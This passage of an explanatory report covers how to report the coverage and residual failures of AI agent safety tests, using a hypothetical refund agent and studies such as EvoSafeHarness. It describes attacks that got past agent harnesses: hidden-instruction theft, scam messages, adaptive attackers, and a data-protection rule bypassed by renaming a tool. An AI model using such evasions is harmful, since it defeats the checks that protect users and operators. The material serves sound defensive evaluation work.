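Slices describe only the conditions somebody has listed. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) adds an explicit term for all other conditions. It proposes a template for part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The template covers crashes caused by a car misperceiving its surroundings, such as when it fails to detect an oncoming vehicle while waiting to turn left.

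They divide these crashes into non-overlapping patterns and set a limit γᵢ on the probability of each. If γ_res is the limit for crashes that fit none of the patterns, the overall limit γ must satisfy

γ ≥ γ_res + γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₙ.

The limit for a pattern is the product of three limits: how often the driving situation arises, how often the relevant misperception occurs in it, and how often that misperception leads to a crash. Salay and colleagues describe the total as a risk budget that engineers can allocate among the patterns.

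The refund shop could do the same with a limit of 1% of actions, allotting 0.1 percentage points to the order system and 0.7 to store credit, and keeping 0.2 in reserve for anything not on the list. In the test, the order system accounted for 0.09 points and store credit for 1.0, so the shop exceeds its limit even before counting violations from anything not on the list. If the shop writes down a reserve, somebody also has to justify its size.

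To estimate the residual for cars, Salay and colleagues suggest using a list of pre-crash scenarios from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The scenarios account for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves a residual of 0.6%. Their stated assumptions are that data on crashes caused by people apply to automated cars and that only reported light-vehicle crashes matter.

The first assumption is more doubtful, since a computer may well fail in situations that people handle easily. The 0.6% is a share of crashes, not a probability of crashing, so it has to be multiplied by a crash rate before it can serve as γ_res. The share also changes as the car improves. If an automated car avoided nine out of ten of the listed crashes but none of the others, the unlisted ones would make up 5.7% of those that remained. Still, stating the 0.6% residual and its two assumptions, instead of omitting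 the term, gives critics something specific to dispute.

Even with a complete list of scenarios, Salay and colleagues require separate evidence that the engineers have identified every kind of misperception that could cause a crash within each scenario. For the shop, this would mean checking that the rules on card refunds cover every way a card refund can go wrong, such as a claim for goods the customer damaged.

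### Residuals by category

When a defence has been tested on many kinds of attack, evaluators can report where the remaining failures are. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this in detail in *EvoSafeHarness*. Their method uses a language model to design a harness (the written policy and program code around an agent's model) and revises the design based on its failures. They built a separate harness for each combination of five models and three domains of the DTAP benchmark, then tested the harnesses on attacks that were not used to design them.

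| Domain | Attacks | Succeeded without harness | Succeeded with harness | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File systems | 350 | 201 | 57 | 72% |
| Finance | 350 | 129 | 41 | 68% |
| Telecom | 350 | 149 | 7 | 95% |
| All | 1,050 | 479 | 105 | 78% |

More than half of the remaining successes are in file systems, so further work there could prevent the most attacks. But attacks on file systems also succeeded most often to begin with, and the harnesses reduced successes by the smallest proportion in finance. Readers need both the baseline and the residual to see this.

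DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounts for 31 of the 57 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for none, so a company that uses Sonnet would learn little about its own risk from the pooled figure for file systems.

Li and colleagues also divide the attacks into 53 types of risk, and the harnesses made no difference for three of them: scams aimed at a client (9 of 15 attacks succeeded), soliciting options trades (3 of 10) and financial fraud in telecom (5 of 30). In these cases the agent carries out a normal duty, such as emailing the person named in the request, and the harm is in the content of the message. The search produced no check that could separate such actions from legitimate ones. An operator who saw only the 78% reduction wouldn't know that client scams were succeeding as often as before.

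Violation rates for small categories should be read with caution. For theft of trade secrets through hidden instructions, successful attacks fell from three in five to zero in five. Those five attempts are one attack tried on five models. Even if they were independent, zero successes in five would give a 95% upper bound of 45% on the success rate.

Li and colleagues ran the same attacks with and without the harness, so they could also count the attacks that succeeded only with it. The harness stopped 385 attacks that had succeeded without it. Of the 105 that succeeded with it, 94 had also succeeded without it and 11 had failed. Some of the 11 may just reflect variation between runs, but readers given only the net reduction would not know that there were any new successes to examine.

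### Safety criteria that a run never tests

Evaluators can report a test's coverage in the same way. In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues), which tested whether agents leak data during routine office work with no attacker involved. Each of the 12 tasks has specific yes-or-no criteria, for example that an email to a new employee doesn't disclose a colleague's health information. An agent that never sends the email can't break this criterion, but it hasn't shown that it would respect it either. Baek and colleagues mark such a criterion "not applicable" and leave it out of the safety rate. They also publish the share of criteria marked this way, because an agent that often fails before the risky step could otherwise look safe.

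These are the results when the Korean institute ran its own six tasks, ten times per model:

| Model | Criteria met | Safety rate | Criteria not tested | Rate if none of those were met | Rate if all were met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 of 334 | 83.8% | 16 of 350 (4.6%) | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| B | 292 of 320 | 91.2% | 30 of 350 (8.6%) | 83.4% | 92.0% |
| C | 227 of 283 | 80.2% | 67 of 350 (19.1%) | 64.9% | 84.0% |

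The last two columns are calculated from the published counts. Models A and C have fairly similar safety rates, but almost a fifth of C's criteria were never tested, so its range is about four times as wide as A's. B's published lead over A is also less certain than it seems, because their ranges overlap slightly.

The share of untested criteria depends on the test as well as the model. The two institutes built their test environments separately and ran each other's tasks. On the six Singaporean tasks, 2.1% of model A's criteria went untested in Singapore's environment and 12.8% in Korea's. We therefore can't assume that an untested share measured in one environment holds in another, let alone in real use.

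Baek and colleagues also excluded runs that hit a length limit. This excluded 17 of the 180 runs when Singapore ran the Korean tasks, and the tables show how many were excluded for each model.

A test like this can't show how often each situation arises in practice, but monitoring after deployment can. As Singh notes, the 2023 risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, calls for such monitoring, including incident response. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to set it up.

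### A reporting table for the refund agent

The table below applies these practices to the shop's original test of 1,000 runs. Suppose also that 105 runs contain a violation, and that the agent completed the customer's request in 870 runs, breaking no rule in 800 of them. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, assuming independent runs.

| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Covered situations | Look-ups and card refunds in the order system; definition fixed before the first test run |
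| System version | Version numbers of the model, its instructions, the tools, the gate and the refund policy |
| Test mix | Eight look-ups, one card refund and one store credit per run |
| Coverage by action | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) |
| Coverage by run | 0 of 1,000 runs fully covered |
| Coverage by violation | 60 of 160 attempted violations (37.5%) |
| Covered rate | 9 in 9,000, or 0.1% (0.05% to 0.19%) |
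| Uncovered rate | 100 in 1,000, or 10% (8.2% to 12.0%) |
| End-to-end rate | 109 in 10,000, or 1.09% (0.9% to 1.3%) |
| Runs with a violation | 105 in 1,000, or 10.5% (8.7% to 12.6%) |
| Same tasks without the gate | 160 violations in 10,000 actions, or 1.6% |
| Excluded runs | None |
| Requests completed | 870 with the gate, 800 of them without a violation; 880 and 755 without the gate |
| Uncovered actions | Executed without a check |
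| Store credits in real use | Share not yet known |

Coverage by violation best shows what the gate can achieve. The gate examines 90% of actions but only 37.5% of the violations the agent attempts, so it could stop no more than that. To calculate this coverage, the shop needs a way to recognise violations without relying on the gate, and it has to test store credit.

The baseline without the gate matters because the end-to-end rate also depends on the agent's model. A model that rarely commits violations on its own might score below 1.09% even with a useless gate. For example, in Li and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, only ten of 210 attacks succeeded without a harness, so the harness could have prevented at most ten.

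If some runs had ended without a score, the shop would report how many and why. It would also give three violation rates, one excluding those runs, one counting them as compliant and one counting them as violations. If it had evidence about particular rules, it could attach a ledger like Huang's, showing which of them the tests had established.

The version entry needs to include whatever produced the defence. When Li and colleagues had four models design harnesses for the same agent, the average attack success rate ranged from 5.2% to 17.6%. Each figure comes from one search per domain, so part of this spread may be luck, but a rate measured with one generated harness still shouldn't be used for another.

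A report of an attack test also has to state how many attempts the attacker gets. Li and colleagues tested one frozen harness and let an attacker revise its text after each failure. The share of tasks on which an attack had succeeded rose from 10.7% with the original attacks to 17.9% after 16 further attempts. Either figure could appear in a report as "the attack success rate".

Giving every kind of action its own row in the table would loosen the bound on each one. Singh points out that dividing a fixed number of tests among more categories leaves fewer in each and requires a stricter standard of proof if all the results must hold at once. With 3,000 runs and no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.1%. Split into ten categories of 300, the same runs give a bound of 1% for any one category, or about 1.8% if the shop wants 95% confidence in all ten at once. The shop should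 therefore separate the categories that differ in violation rate, in harm or in whether the gate checks them, and combine the rest.

### Definitions chosen to flatter

A developer who defines coverage can choose a definition that makes the defence look good. Suppose the shop discovers after the test that seven of the nine bad card refunds were for orders paid with two cards, and that there were 50 refunds on such orders in all. It then declares that the gate was never meant to cover them.

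| | Original definition | Revised definition |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by action | 90% | 89.5% |
| Covered rate | 9 in 9,000 (0.10%) | 2 in 8,950 (0.02%) |
| Uncovered rate | 100 in 1,000 (10.0%) | 107 in 1,050 (10.2%) |
| End-to-end rate | 109 in 10,000 (1.09%) | 109 in 10,000 (1.09%) |

The covered rate falls by more than three quarters while coverage hardly changes, so the shop should settle the definition of coverage before testing. The end-to-end rate is a further safeguard, because redefining coverage moves violations between rows without changing the total.

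The total can also mislead, because padding the test with harmless actions lowers it. If the agent made 16 look-ups per run instead of eight, coverage by action would rise to 94.4% and the end-to-end rate would fall to 0.61%, with the same number of wrong payments. Coverage by violation would stay at 37.5%, and the rate per run at 10.5%. Reporting results in several units makes it much harder to make them look better this way, because a change that improves one figure often leaves another unchanged.

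None of this helps if the shop leaves store credit out of the test. The best protection is to have someone else derive the test from what the agent does in the business, as Microsoft did when it tested the banking agent against the bank's general requirement. A precise definition can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine an evaluator who defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply this definition consistently, but the results wouldn't measure safety.

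Developers can also unintentionally overstate how well a defence works by testing it on the tasks they used to tune it. Li and colleagues normally have a separate model review each proposed harness for rules that a trivial change would defeat. They score a harness by subtracting the percentage of attacks that succeeded from the percentage of ordinary tasks completed. When they left out the review in the telecom domain, the resulting harness scored higher on the tuning tasks (95 against 85) but lower on new tasks (76.2 against 85.2). One of its rules protected personal data only when the agent used either of two named tools, so an equally capable tool with a different name would have bypassed it. These are single searches, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the flaw in the rule is plain from its code. Coverage figures should likewise come from tasks that the defence's designers haven't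 used.

### Situations nobody has listed

An evaluator can't list the situations nobody has thought of, but can still estimate how often real cases fall outside the list. The shop could draw 300 real conversations at random and have someone try to assign each one to a category in the table. If all 300 fit, the 95% upper bound on the share of conversations that don't fit is 1%.

This puts an upper limit on how common unlisted situations are, but not on how much harm they do. If an unlisted action could empty the shop's bank account, even a 1% share would be too high, and the shop would need a hard limit on what any action can spend. Before launch, the shop has no real conversations and has to use a substitute, such as records of what its human staff handled. It would then be assuming, as Salay and colleagues do about crashes, that cases from human work resemble those the machine will encounter.

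A known gap should stay on record until someone closes it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for this, drawing on practices in safety engineering and AI auditing. A defeater is a reason to doubt a safety argument. Its card records how it was found, how severe and how likely it is, which component it affects, and what would trigger a reassessment. The shop's card for store credit might name the loyalty system as the component and a rise in the number of credits as the trigger. Such cards can make a developer's report look worse than that of a competitor who hasn't looked for gaps, so buyers comparing the two should ask how each developer searched.

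### Private data on real use

Companies rarely want to publish what their customers do, and a developer who sells the same agent to many businesses may not be allowed to see it.

If the developer publishes the covered and uncovered rates separately, each buyer can apply its own share of uncovered actions without revealing its records, and the developer doesn't have to supply that share. With the shop's rates of 0.1% and 10%, a business in which 2% of the agent's actions are store credits would expect about 0.3% of actions to be violations, and one with 30% would expect about 3.1%. The calculation assumes that store credits lead to violations as often in the buyer's business as they did in the test, so a buyer with unusual rules for credit should run its own test.

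A list of unchecked actions is also useful to criminals. The shop could give the detailed list to buyers and auditors in confidence and publish only the totals, which still show that a tenth of the tested actions had no check. But secrecy is weak protection for an action that any customer can request, because a fraudster can find the gap by requesting one. It would be better for the gate to refuse store credits, or send them to staff, until it has rules for them.

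### Buyers who want one number

Many buyers will read only one figure, and if given a long table, they may pick the most favourable row. Combining everything into one score doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues rank harnesses by the percentage of ordinary tasks completed minus the percentage of attacks that succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score barely rose with its harnesses, from 79.7 to 80.2. Successful attacks fell from ten to two, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks (73 of 90, down from 76). A bank and a hobbyist would weigh those changes very differently, but both would see the same score.

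The most defensible single number is the end-to-end rate, reported with the test mix: "In tests where one action in ten was a store credit, 1.1% of the agent's actions broke the refund policy." A buyer who sees only "0.1% of covered actions" and doesn't read the table could mistake about a tenth of the risk for all of it. If violations differ greatly in harm, the number should be the expected loss instead.

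A developer that hasn't tested the uncovered actions can still report one number, the upper end of the possible range. For the shop, that would be 10.09% of actions. This would look much worse than a competitor's 0.1%, but the shop could bring it down to about 1.3% by testing 1,000 store credits.
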